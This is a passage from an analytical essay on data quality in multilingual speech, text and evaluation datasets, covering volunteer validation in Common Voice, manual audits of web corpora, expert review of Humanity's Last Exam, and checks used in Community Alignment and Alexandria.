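The two-vote rule does nothing for a clip that nobody plays. In June 2026 about a quarter of the read recordings were still waiting for a decision, and about 40 percent of the spontaneous ones. The backlog varies enormously by language. This table compares version 17 with version 25, the March 2026 release:

| Language | Recorded, v17 (hours) | Validated, v17 | Recorded, v25 | Validated, v25 |
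|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 3,587 | 2,698 | 3,891 | 3,360 |
| English | 3,507 | 2,615 | 3,766 | 2,752 |
| Spanish | 2,219 | 562 | 2,275 | 593 |

Between the two versions, Catalan speakers recorded about 300 more hours, but the validated total rose by about 660, so they were also validating old recordings. Mozilla Common Voice now lists 86 percent of the Catalan hours as validated, compared with 26 percent of the Spanish hours. The validated Spanish total grew by only about 30 hours over eight releases. Spanish has far more speakers than Catalan, so the shortage is of organised reviewers. Bengali had an even lower validated share in version 17, with 54 hours out of 1,273.

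A developer who needs Spanish speech can use the 593 validated hours or take all 2,275 and accept an unknown share of bad recordings. Many would probably take the larger set and filter it by machine. A volunteer called dabinat wrote a script to find bad clips that reviewers had already approved. It looks for a large gap between the number of words in the sentence and the number a program detects in the recording.

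### What native speakers found

The broadest check of Common Voice came from a team at Google. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined version 17 alongside two professionally made collections, FLEURS and VoxPopuli. For FLEURS, translators put English Wikipedia sentences into 101 languages and native speakers read them aloud. VoxPopuli consists of speeches from the European Parliament. The team used software to measure clip length, noise and the proportion of speech, and asked native speakers of around 40 languages to read and listen to 100 random samples from each dataset in their language.

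Checking a hundred clips is enough to reveal a common fault, but gives only a rough estimate of how often it occurs. If 10 of the 100 are faulty, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. The most useful results are therefore the kinds of fault found. A conscientious reviewer would have approved clips with many of these faults.

Some sentences were so repetitive that they were hardly worth reading aloud. Volunteers had supplied hundreds of Catalan sentences that read "I have never been to" followed by the name of a town, and hundreds of Chinese ones that differ only in the rank someone achieved in an imperial examination. Russian has had the same problem. A complaint in *Russian senteces are low quality* lists a run of sentences announcing a speech by the president of Cyprus, of Palau, of Peru and so on. A clear reading of any of these sentences should get its two votes,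 but a model trained on them gets the same few words over and over.

English has more variety, but Wikipedia supplied 93 percent of its sentences. Volunteers therefore read some sentences that few people would say to their phones, such as "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney."

Many clips were also short, with a median under four seconds in 35 languages, usually because the text was a phrase or a single word. A short text leaves a larger share of the clip silent, because the reader takes time to start and stop the recording. In Serbian, Basaa (a language of Cameroon) and Zaza (spoken in Turkey), speech took up less than half of the audio, so the published hours overstate how much speech is available for training.

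### Labels and spelling

Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, which spell many everyday words differently ("I" is *jeg* in Bokmål and *eg* in Nynorsk). Common Voice labels its Norwegian set as Nynorsk, but Lau and colleagues found that 8 percent of its sentences were in Bokmål and another 14 percent mixed the two. Reviewers vote on whether the audio matches the text, so they have no reason to reject a Bokmål sentence that is read correctly.

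To see how much spelling matters, the team tested a model trained on Bokmål on both Common Voice and FLEURS, whose Norwegian is mostly Bokmål. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate was 49.1 percent on Common Voice and 23.8 percent on FLEURS. Omissions and insertions were about equally common on both. Nearly all of the difference came from wrong words, most of which were spelled according to the other written standard. The recordings also differed, which could explain some of the gap, but the pattern of errors makes spelling by far the most likely cause.

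Professional work did not prevent mislabelling. The team's program recognised none of the sentences in the FLEURS set labelled as Cantonese as written Cantonese. Nine-tenths were in standard written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin and used in Hong Kong for formal writing. Common Voice's Cantonese set was labelled more accurately, with about three-quarters of its sentences clearly Cantonese and almost none clearly standard Chinese. However, its separate set for Hong Kong Chinese mixed the two.

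The worst case was Taiwanese Southern Min, which most of its speakers rarely read or write. Nearly every text was a word or short phrase, often a place name, written once in Chinese characters and again in Latin letters. People read it aloud only once, so each word appeared twice in the transcript but once in the recording. A model trained on such pairs would learn to write every word twice.

Lau and colleagues asked the contributors why they had done this. Some speakers could read only the characters and others only the Latin spelling, so the organisers had sensibly included both to let everyone take part. Reviewers presumably accepted the recordings because they could see that the speaker had said the right word. Volunteers had recorded about 20 hours, but less than half of it was speech, and Lau and colleagues considered the set nearly unusable without major cleaning.

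They recommend deciding on script, dialect and level of formality with speakers and linguists before collection begins, and then telling contributors what was decided. That would have helped in Taiwan, though choosing a script would have excluded people who could not read it. Mozilla has since begun to tag some spontaneous recordings whose transcripts contain an unexpected writing system or mix two.

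### Whose voices

Two-vote checking does not measure how many people recorded the clips. Mbum, a language of Cameroon and neighbouring countries, has ten hours of speech, almost all of it validated. According to Mozilla Common Voice, these hours came from seven speakers reading 923 sentences, with about six recordings of each sentence. A larger share of the speech is validated for Mbum than for Spanish, but a model trained on the Mbum data will learn from only seven voices. Version 17 had three languages with only one speaker each, although none had more than a few minutes of audio. Macedonian was a more serious case, with 23 hours from 19 people.

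Contributions are uneven even in large languages. Nearly four in five English speakers in the dataset did not give their gender, and 85 percent of those who did were men. The 267 people who described their accent as Scottish recorded about 255 clips each, ten times the average per speaker in the English set.

These counts of speakers are counts of identifiers. A family or classroom may share one account, and someone who records without logging in may get a new identifier each time. In *Quantifying and Reducing Speaker Heterogeneity within the Common Voice Corpus* (2025), Zhang, Farhadipour and colleagues addressed the problem of several people sharing an identifier, using only validated clips from 76 languages. They had a program score how similar the voice in each identifier's last clip was to the voice in each of its other clips, which took more than nine million comparisons. To decide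 what score should count as a different person, five of the researchers listened to 2,280 pairs. At a score of 0.354, listeners were equally likely to say "same" or "different".

On average, 3.5 percent of a language's clips fell below that line. The median was 1.6 percent, because a few languages raised the average, with Taiwanese Southern Min the highest at 21.8 percent. That figure may be partly an artefact, since such programs do badly on very short clips. The human judgements were not very reliable either, as the five listeners were not unanimous on any of the 150 pairs they all heard. The result is good enough for discarding doubtful clips but not for counting people.

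A newer worry is that some clips contain synthetic voices. In September 2026 a volunteer named Libra reported on Mozilla's forum, in *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices*, that 40 to 50 percent of the 100 to 200 Russian clips they had just checked were synthetic. These were only the clips the site served to one reviewer, perhaps mostly from one uploader, so they are little evidence about the Russian dataset as a whole. Someone replying on the project's behalf said that synthetic voices were unwelcome and that reviewers should vote no.

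The documentation, however, defines an approving vote as a statement that the audio matches the text, so a good synthetic voice qualifies for approval. Another contributor had assumed that artificial voices were included deliberately. Libra suggested removing everything from the accounts responsible, which would be quicker than voting on each clip but could lose genuine voices where several people had shared an account.

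### Quran Voice tests its reviewers first

Common Voice lets anyone review recordings, but Quran Voice, a smaller volunteer project, required reviewers to qualify. *Quranic Audio Dataset* (Salameh, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's effort to record people who were still learning to recite the Quran, so that software could point out their mistakes. An app for learners collected about 7,000 recitations from 1,287 people. Volunteers who could recite well then sorted the recitations into six categories: correct, containing a mistake, incomplete, a different verse, several verses, or empty and unrelated.

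The project checked its reviewers at three points:

1. **Entry.** A newcomer labelled eight recordings that experts had already labelled. Anyone who made more than one mistake on the four recordings that were correct or contained a mistake, or more than two on the other four, had to try again.
2. **During the work.** The site mixed in control tasks with known answers and adjusted each reviewer's score accordingly.
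3. **Combining the labels.** Three people judged each recording, and those with better scores had more weight in the vote.

The entry test sharply reduced the workforce. Of 322 people who registered, 148 tried it and 71 passed. The 62 who went on to review produced final labels for 1,166 recordings, a sixth of the collection. Salameh and colleagues suspect that some people also held back because they feared misjudging a sacred text or because no religious organisation backed the site.

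The average reviewer was right 77 percent of the time. When experts labelled 50 of the finished recordings, they agreed with the combined label on 47, or 94 percent. If three reviewers who were each right 77 percent of the time chose between two options, their majority would be right about 87 percent of the time. The higher figure is plausible because there were six categories, so two reviewers who were wrong would often choose different wrong answers. But with a sample of 50, the true figure could be as low as 84 percent.

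Experts wrote the first control tasks, but the project later added recordings on which all its reviewers had agreed. If those reviewers had all made the same mistake, it became an official answer, and a reviewer who gave the correct label lost points. Agreement between reviewers was far from complete, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. On 42 of 958 recordings, all three reviewers chose different labels, often because the categories overlapped.

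An entry test like this would suit Common Voice, where a newcomer could learn from eight clips what approval means and whether a foreign accent matters. It would have helped little with Taiwanese Southern Min, where the reviewers understood the recordings and the problem was in the text. Common Voice could also hardly manage without half of its Spanish-language reviewers if the test turned that many away.

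### Omnilingual ASR pays for recordings and inspection

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech recognition system covering more than 1,600 languages. For this system, Meta took the expensive route of commissioning new recordings through local organisations that found and paid native speakers. It aimed for ten hours per language from ten people. Speakers answered questions, such as whether a few close friends are better than many casual acquaintances, so their speech was natural but had to be transcribed afterwards. The recordings provided about 3,350 hours of training data in 348 languages.

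Programs first screened the files for damage, odd lengths and noise, and linguists inspected a few from every language, starting with those that looked suspicious. The suppliers received this feedback while still working. Trained technicians then examined the final deliveries for 279 languages, playing each recording beside its transcript and marking faults as minor (an occasional mild cough) or critical (a rooster in the background). Suppliers redid faulty work where they could, which a project can't ask of volunteers who have moved on. Meta left out the faulty work that wasn't redone.

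The most common critical fault in transcripts was text that didn't match the recording (51 percent), followed by incomplete or summarised text (22 percent) and the wrong writing system (11 percent). These are probably shares of the faulty files, although Keren and colleagues label them as percentages of files, because the paper describes mismatches still present at the final cleaning as rare. Most mismatches had a simple cause that a supplier could fix quickly, such as files in the wrong order.

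The team also tested the language labels. For each of 206 languages, a second supplier played one to five recordings to proficient speakers, showed them up to ten transcripts, and asked whether this was their language. The label was wrong for 20 languages, nearly one in ten, even though Meta was paying organisations to get it right. Arabic and Fula, a West African language with many varieties, were especially difficult. Common Voice doesn't ask its reviewers this question, although doing so would take only a handful of speakers per language.

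Meta avoided disputes over spelling partly by including only languages with an established writing system that their speakers use and understand. It also recorded the script as part of each label. These choices keep the data consistent but can exclude communities that are still working out how to write their language.

Meta also trained its system on Common Voice and helped to fund a Mozilla programme that brought in more than 170 new language communities. The programme supplied 1,940 hours of training data in 177 languages. That is about 11 hours per language, slightly more than the average for the recordings Meta commissioned itself.

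## Manual audits: what a sample read by speakers or experts reveals

In a manual audit, speakers of a language or experts in a subject read a random sample of a dataset and judge each item. The share of faulty items in the sample is used to estimate the share in the whole dataset. The Google team that had native speakers check 100 Common Voice samples per language carried out such an audit. Aya's approval ratios, by contrast, did not come from a random sample.

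### Reading what programs had collected

Around 2020, developers could download web text in more than a hundred languages. Programs had gathered the text, sorted it by guessing the language of each page or line and, for translation models, matched sentences with their supposed translations on other pages. Hardly anyone had read the results in the smaller languages. For CCAligned, one such collection, people checked whether whole documents matched, but only in six languages. The only other check was the scores of translation models trained on the data, also in just six languages, all European.

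For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers from language-technology research who between them knew about 70 languages well. The team read sentences from three collections of sentence pairs (CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix) and two of single-language text (OSCAR and mC4). Google had used mC4 to train mT5, the model from which Aya 101 was later built.

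From each language they chose in each collection, the team drew 100 random lines, or took everything if there were fewer. CCAligned's Silesian part had only 12 pairs, none of them correct. The team always included at least the ten smallest languages in a collection and added others for which it had speakers. One volunteer then gave each line one of these labels:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct: natural sentence | "Transforming your swimming pool into a pond", with a sound German translation |
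| Correct: word or short phrase | "movies, dad", with the Italian for the same |
| Correct: boilerplate | "Reference number: 13634", with its translation |
| Wrong translation | A sentence naming Britain's prime minister, paired with a Dutch one naming the prime minister of the Netherlands |
| Wrong language | Text filed as Hawaiian that is in Twi |
| Not language | "EntryScan 4 _" |

A native speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while volunteers who did not know a language sometimes spent two hours on a sample, using dictionaries and a search engine.

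Of the 205 samples, each from one language in one collection, 15 contained no correct lines and 87 were less than half correct. These figures are generous because Kreutzer and colleagues wanted an upper limit on quality. They told volunteers to accept a flawed translation if most of the meaning came across, and they counted fragments and boilerplate as correct. In the Spanish part of CCAligned, 58 percent of pairs passed, but only 17 percent were natural sentences.

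Some labels were wrong for an entire language. In JW300, another collection, which the team checked only for labelling errors, 48 of the 417 language codes stood for sign languages, but the text under them was in unrelated spoken languages, mostly English or Spanish. The "Zambian Sign Language" data consisted of English sentences paired with copies of themselves, probably because the original web pages had videos with a sign-language interpreter.

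### Why an average hides the worst languages

Developers had missed these faults partly because they looked at totals. Suppose a collection has nine million English sentences, 99 percent of them correct, and 100,000 sentences in each of nine smaller languages, 10 percent of them correct. A random sample of the whole collection would be about 91 percent correct, while the average across the ten languages, weighted equally, would be about 19 percent.

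The real collections show the same effect:

| Collection | Languages audited | Correct, weighted by size | Correct, languages weighted equally | Languages under 50% correct | Languages with none correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 54% | 29% | 44 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 83% | 76% | 4 | 0 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 51% | 24% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 99% | 87% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 93% | 72% | 9 | 0 |

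English makes up 43 percent of OSCAR's sentences, and 63 percent of mC4's sentences are in its eight largest languages, all of which have nearly faultless text. A developer who reads a few hundred random sentences from either corpus will therefore be satisfied with its quality.

Weighting languages equally is fairer to small ones, but the average can still hide languages with very poor data. OSCAR has the best equal-weight average of the five, but it has as many languages with no correct lines as CCAligned does. Anyone using a particular language needs the figure for that language, which is why Kreutzer and colleagues published the full list. Even a large dataset can be mostly wrong. CCAligned had 1.5 million pairs in Javanese, of which about 5 percent were correct.

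### What 100 items can show

Ten faulty items in 100, as in the Common Voice example, leave a wide range of possible true rates. A standard way to calculate that range (the Wilson interval) keeps every rate p that satisfies

|0.10 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 100)

The square root is the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true rate, and about 95 percent of samples land within 1.96 times that distance. The true rates that would put this sample within that limit run from 5.5 to 17.4 percent. Finding 100 faults in 1,000 items narrows the range to between 8.3 and 12.0 percent, so ten times as much reading makes the interval about a third as wide.

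A dataset may also contain faults even when a sample of it shows none. If 3 percent of the items were faulty, the chance of drawing 100 sound items in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. A clean sample of 100 therefore makes a fault rate much above 3 percent unlikely, but it is quite compatible with 1 or 2 percent. Similarly, a language in which volunteers found nothing correct may still have some correct data. CCAligned had about 73,000 pairs in Fula, one of these languages, and up to 3 percent of them, or about 2,200, could be correct.

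The size of a dataset hardly affects how much a random sample reveals about it. A random sample of 100 lines is as informative about a billion sentences as about 100,000, so Kreutzer and colleagues could learn about the OSCAR languages they audited by reading only about 0.00004 percent of the sentences.

Small audits usually miss rare faults. If one item in 1,000 contains somebody's home address, a sample of 100 has less than a one in ten chance of including one. Auditors would have to read about 3,000 items for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. For rare but serious faults, a program that searches the whole dataset, or a button that lets users report them, will usually work better than an audit.

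### Auditors who did not speak the language

No one on the team spoke some of the languages, so volunteers made educated guesses. To test how accurate such guesses were, Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers label samples that a speaker had already labelled. On OSCAR, the non-speakers gave the same label as the speaker 98 percent of the time. On CCAligned, they agreed 79 percent of the time on whether a pair was correct. When all six CCAligned labels were compared, the paper reports mean agreement of 66 percent, although the ten languages it lists average only 54 percent.

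Kreutzer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that good annotation does not require proficiency. The figures for individual languages make me more cautious. Agreement can be high simply because one verdict is much more common, as with two reviewers who approve nearly everything. The third column below shows the score of a person who gives every pair the more common verdict without looking at any.

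| CCAligned sample | Correct, according to the speaker | Score without looking | Non-speaker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 5% | 95% | 92% |
| Bambara | 6% | 94% | 96% |
| Italian | 36% | 64% | 69% |
| Turkish | 45% | 55% | 64% |
| Chinese (Taiwan) | 46% | 54% | 81% |
| Spanish | 58% | 58% | 91% |

In Javanese, the non-speaker did slightly worse than someone who marked everything as faulty would have. In Italian and Turkish, the non-speakers did only a little better than that baseline. They did much better in Spanish and Chinese, perhaps because the faults were easier to see or because they knew a related language or could read some of the script.

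People who don't speak a language can still find severe problems in its data. Anyone can see that a "translation" contains different numbers from the original or is in the wrong alphabet, and searching for a sentence online often leads to a page that names its language. A volunteer who knows no Bambara can reliably report that the Bambara data is mostly junk. Judging whether a plausible Turkish translation is correct requires someone who knows Turkish.

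### From crawling to machine translation

Kreutzer and colleagues urged developers to read a sample of any dataset before releasing or using it, and not to release a language's data if it contains almost no real text. Later collections have changed their methods. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by the chip company NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, describes how FineWeb2 adapts its processing to each combination of language and script, and how HPLT 3.0 records where its text came from.

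Better methods of cleaning web text cannot add text that was never there. FineWeb has more than 14 trillion English words, while FineWeb2 has about 11 billion in Hindi. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat therefore machine-translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing 2.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. For the twelve largest languages, one model, Google's Gemma 4, translated the documents, judged the translations and rewrote those it rejected. Translated text is much less likely to be in the wrong language, but its quality depends on whether a model can judge translations.

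The same project offers some evidence on that question, from test sets and not from the training data. It translated well-known English tests into Indian languages in four steps:

1. A leading language model translated each question.
2. A model acting as judge listed the errors and gave a score out of 100. A translation needed 98 to pass, and 89.8 percent did.
3. A model corrected the errors in the rest, and the judge scored them again. Just under half then passed.
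4. Native speakers read every item that still failed and a random fifth of those that had passed.

The native speakers accepted only 73.1 percent of the items that the judge had passed, and found that 45 percent of the items it had finally rejected needed no changes. Translations that the judge passed were therefore more likely to be good, but a reader would expect a threshold of 98 out of 100 to let through far fewer than 27 bad items in every 100.

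The released tests include the native speakers' corrections. But those speakers checked only a fifth of the machine-approved items, and if the other four-fifths resemble that sample, more than 21 percent of all machine-approved items are still faulty. One caption in the paper describes the spot check as covering only items that had passed after a correction. In that case, the 73.1 percent figure would apply only to the harder items, and the rest might have fewer faults.

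The overall rate again hides large differences between languages. Reviewers accepted 95.9 percent of the Nepali items but only 49.2 percent of the Urdu ones and 46.6 percent of the Tamil ones. Acceptance rates alone cannot show whether the models produced better translations in Nepali than in Tamil or the Tamil reviewers were stricter. The Nepali reviewers also edited 60.3 percent of the items they read, so they seem to have used "valid" to mean something like "good enough". The Tamil reviewers may have failed any item they wanted to change.

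The 27 percent fault rate for test questions can't be assumed to hold for the project's training data, because a small translation error can ruin a test question. If a translator weakens the word "except" in "all of the following except", the answer marked correct becomes wrong. The same error in one of two billion training documents does little harm.

### An audit of Kurdish speech translations

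Central Kurdish has nearly eight million native speakers and is an official language of Iraq. In the 2021 audit, four out of 100 CCAligned pairs in the language were correct, and almost half contained something other than language. Mohammadamini, Jaff and colleagues (2026), in *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation*, built a corpus from a far better source, the subtitles of TED talks. Volunteers had translated the subtitles, and an experienced translator reviewed every submission. Many of the volunteers were students at Koya University who attended four three-hour workshops and worked in groups of four or five. The corpus pairs about 91,000 clips of English speech with Kurdish text.

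The team checked 1,000 random pairs. The English and Kurdish texts matched every time, and the faults were in the audio:

| Match between clip and English text | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct | 922 |
| Off by a few milliseconds | 53 |
| Off by more than one word | 16 |
| Clip and text do not match | 7 |
| Speech not in English | 2 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure as 925, but then the rows would add up to 1,003.)

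To remove the bad clips, Mohammadamini and colleagues ran a speech recognition program over the whole corpus and discarded about 4,000 clips whose automatic transcript differed too much from the text. They report that this removed every mismatched and non-English clip, because they found none in a sample of 1,000 pairs after filtering. But even with no bad pairs in that sample, the filtered corpus could still contain them at a rate of 0.3 percent, or about 260 pairs. The filter must also have discarded many usable clips, because the first audit found 25 serious faults per 1,000 pairs, which suggests only about 2,300 in the corpus, compared with the 4,000 clips removed.

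Three professional translators then scored 500 of the translations from 0 to 5 on four criteria.

| | Accuracy | Fluency | Cultural fit | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First translator | 4.68 | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.73 |
| Second translator | 4.30 | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.41 |
| Third translator | 3.83 | 3.80 | 3.76 | 4.03 |

Each translator's four scores are within 0.3 points of one another, but the first and third translators differ by at least 0.7 points on every criterion. The scores therefore depended more on the translator than on the criterion. With only one translator, the paper might have reported an accuracy of 4.68 or 3.83, and readers could not have seen how much the figure depended on who gave the score.

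All three translators gave spelling their highest marks, but it was the corpus's most widespread problem. Central Kurdish has no fully settled spelling, and the volunteers had written the same words in different ways. One of the team's correction lists changed about 150,000 words, a tenth of the Kurdish text. The translators probably missed this because they read one sentence at a time, and each spelling looked acceptable on its own. Auditors can find such inconsistencies only by comparing sentences.

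### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that developers use to test models, not to train them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised it in 2024 and 2025, after leading models began to score above 90 percent on older tests. Specialists in many fields wrote the questions, and the exam is a useful case here because experts also reviewed them.

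For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers first tried each question on several leading models and kept it only if the models did badly. One to three experts then reviewed it, and the organisers gave final approval. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

The first step, which filtered out questions that models answered correctly, raised the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and models solve 80 percent of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions, leaving 190. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that finds the true answer doesn't match the key, so the question appears hard. The share of wrong keys rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent (50 out of 240). Reviewers then had to find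 these errors among questions chosen for difficulty, and were allowed to stop after five minutes.

The organisers knew that errors would remain. Soon after the release, Scale AI announced a bug bounty that paid people to report major faults. A bounty helps find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are, because people choose which questions to check and don't report the sound ones.

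In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse estimated that 29 percent of them, give or take 3.7 points, had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. If 29 percent of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score 71 percent. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI analysis. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

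The organisers responded by having experts recheck a health-focused subset of the exam, and they arrived at 18 percent. That figure is outside FutureHouse's margin of 3.7 points, but the margin covers only sampling error, not differences in auditors' standards. The organisers' figure rose to 25 percent when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the choice of how many experts must object, which reviewing more questions would not settle.

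*HLE-Verified* (2026) offers a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam. It revises faulty questions, measures how much the faults had distorted models' scores, and puts disputed questions in a separate set. Separating them seems right to me, because if specialists still disagree about a question after careful review, a doubtful answer key does more harm than no key. The original errors may have spread in the meantime, since the tests that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat assembled for Indian languages include the exam, and an accurate translation would preserve any wrong answers in the key.

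### When consistent labels measure the wrong thing

Disputes like this one concern what a label is supposed to mean, and Harvey and colleagues argue that annotation teams give this too little thought. They treat annotation as measurement, with four stages: a team defines a concept, turns the definition into instructions, applies them to each item, and then checks whether the results are reliable and valid. Agreement between annotators reflects only the third stage, so it cannot reveal a mistake in the first two.

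One of the interviewed researchers had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualise a woman. People in court constantly interrupt one another, and the annotators could not tell whether to count a broken-up exchange once or three times. The team decided to label longer passages, expecting this to improve agreement. But a passage in which someone says five times that a woman "wanted to have sex" then counts the same as one that says it once, although listeners probably react more strongly to the repetition. The labels would miss this difference even if two annotators agreed on every passage.

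Automatic checks can fail in the same way. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited IndicIFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions in Indian languages, and found 2,171 entries in which the scoring program never enforced a rule in the prompt. Such a program is perfectly reliable in the sense that it gives the same verdict every time, but the verdict doesn't show whether the model followed that rule.

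Harvey and colleagues describe several ways to test validity, two of which apply directly to audits. One is to check whether labels predict what they should. Kreutzer and colleagues did this for the 21 languages where they could compare their audit with the performance of a translation model trained on similar data. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences and 0.66 with the total number of sentences. Multiplying the share by the total, which estimates the number of correct sentences, raised the correlation to 0.73. The "correct" label therefore did capture something that matters for training, though the figures are rough with only 21 languages.

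The other test looks for information that a dataset should not contain. Geva, Goldberg and Berant showed in 2019 that, for several widely used tests of language understanding, a program could identify which annotator had written an example. The data reflected the writers' habits as well as the skill it was meant to test. The same thing has very likely happened in campaigns like OpenAssistant and Aya, where a few people wrote much of the text.

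Auditors' own labels need the same scrutiny. Kreutzer and colleagues found that volunteers had understood "boilerplate" and "short phrase" differently, and that the scheme had no category for sentences that were in the right language but unnatural, or in a neighbouring dialect. They recommended adding such categories to later audits.

### Using what an audit finds

An audit of 100 items identifies at most 100 items to correct and leaves the faults in the rest of the dataset. Kreutzer and colleagues tried to clean CCAligned with language identification programs. A simple program could not reliably tell good sentence pairs from bad. A stronger one raised the share of correct pairs in a typical language with poor data from 14 to 44 percent, but it discarded more than three-quarters of the correct pairs. Filtering raised the Lingala data from 8 to 80 percent correct, but it removed half of the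 good sentences and left too little data to be of much use.

Checking every item works better if the dataset is small enough. The team behind the Indian-language tests did this with MILU, a set of questions from Indian examinations, after an audit found questions that referred to missing charts or were cut off. The team repaired 751 entries and deleted 3,567, because charts that had never been collected could not be restored. The three models it retested then scored about 1.5 points higher.

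The results of many audits never reach anyone who could act on them. Eight of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said they looked through a sample of annotations to see whether it passed the "sniff test", but these checks were informal and they did not publish the results. Harvey and colleagues propose a shared repository where dataset users could record what they found. This would take little extra work, because the reading has already been done, and it would keep other teams from choosing a corpus that someone has already abandoned.

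## Stricter checks and AI-written answers: Community Alignment and Alexandria

Audits find faults in finished datasets, but two recent projects did more of the checking during collection. Community Alignment records which chatbot answers people in five countries prefer, and Alexandria contains translations from English into the Arabic dialects of 13 countries. The two projects chose opposite policies on annotators who used AI.

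### Community Alignment and its four answers

Meta first published Community Alignment in July 2025 and collected a second wave of data that autumn. The project grew out of a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses with the output of 21 language models. People in every country differed widely. Some preferred answers that stressed religion, tradition or security, and others preferred reason or individual choice. The models' English answers nearly all leaned towards reason and individual choice, and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

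This is a problem for preference ranking. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and all the answers are secular, an annotator who would rather read about faith cannot show that preference. Meta's team therefore had one model write several answers at once and told it to make them represent diverse values.

Annotators read a prompt and four answers, chose the one they liked best, and continued the conversation for two to four turns. They started with prompts the team supplied and then wrote their own. The dataset contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people, and two-thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see disagreements that a single majority label would hide. The busiest annotator completed 249 conversations, which account for less than half a percent of the choices, so contributor skew is far less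 of a concern than in OpenAssistant or Aya.

The annotators were data workers hired by a labelling platform, which paid them 28 to 90 US dollars an hour, depending on their country and education.

### Ten training tasks and two thresholds

The instructions told annotators to rely only on their own opinion, so no choice could be wrong. The team instead checked whether annotators were reading and could explain their choices.

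Everyone began with ten training tasks, in groups of 500 people who shared a country and language. Of these tasks, 9.4 percent were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a high-school science essay, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. The platform removed anyone who failed two or more tests, and a group could start the main work only after its members had together passed at least 85 percent of their tests.

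These rules were looser than they sound. Each person did ten tasks and saw about one test on average. If the platform assigned tests at random, someone who clicked without reading had only about a 15 percent chance of failing two during training. The group threshold might not have exposed such people either. If a fifth of a group clicked at random and passed one test in four, and everyone else passed every test, the group would score exactly 85 percent. A group threshold is better at exposing a shared problem. If half of the French group fails, for example, the most likely cause is the instructions or the software.

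The written reasons were a more demanding check. During training, annotators had to explain every choice, and trained auditors from Meta and the platform graded a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. A group could proceed only if at least 85 percent of its reasons were of medium or high quality. One annotator wrote that they had picked an answer for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. A reason like that is hard to write without reading the answer, and an auditor can accept it even if they prefer another answer.

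The team continued to ask annotators for reasons on part of the main work. It removed people who kept writing poor ones, who pasted them in, or who seemed to have written them with AI. Zhang and colleagues report that they mostly tried to help annotators improve, but still removed more than 350 who had failed several checks, about one for every ten people whose work is in the dataset.

Grading the reasons also restricted who could take part, even though the project was meant to capture a wider range of views. Annotators had to write their reasons in English, whatever language they were judging, so that the same auditors could read them all. The platform screened applicants for English, which probably made it harder to recruit people with less schooling. In France, half of the annotators had at least some graduate education. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff helped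 them by video call, and many of them finished work late or not at all.

### Alexandria's second reader

Arabic speakers mostly use Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing but speak dialects that differ between countries and even between neighbouring towns. For *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026), 55 people spent six months translating English conversations into these dialects. They produced about 107,000 turns of conversation on 11 subjects, including health, farming and law.

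Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the English conversations, and translators could reject any that did not suit their country. They skipped about 3 percent of the sentences. One Saudi translator found a conversation that placed Umrah, a pilgrimage to Mecca, in Medina.

A second participant from the same country then reviewed each translation without seeing who had written it. The reviewer considered six questions:

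- Does it sound like the dialect?
- Do the word forms fit the gender of the speaker and the person addressed?
- Is it suitably formal or informal?
- Does it keep the meaning of the English?
- Is the punctuation right?
- Does it use foreign words as local people would?

The reviewer then accepted the turn, made a minor edit or reported a major issue. Major issues went back to the translator or to the coordinator for that country.

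Reviewers could correct only typing errors and punctuation when the translator spoke a different dialect from their own. The Palestinian translations alone cover ten local varieties, several of them from single villages. Without this rule, a reviewer from the city of Nablus might have replaced a village's words with her own, and the dataset would have lost the variety it was meant to record. The rule also means that the vocabulary of a village with only one translator may have gone unchecked.

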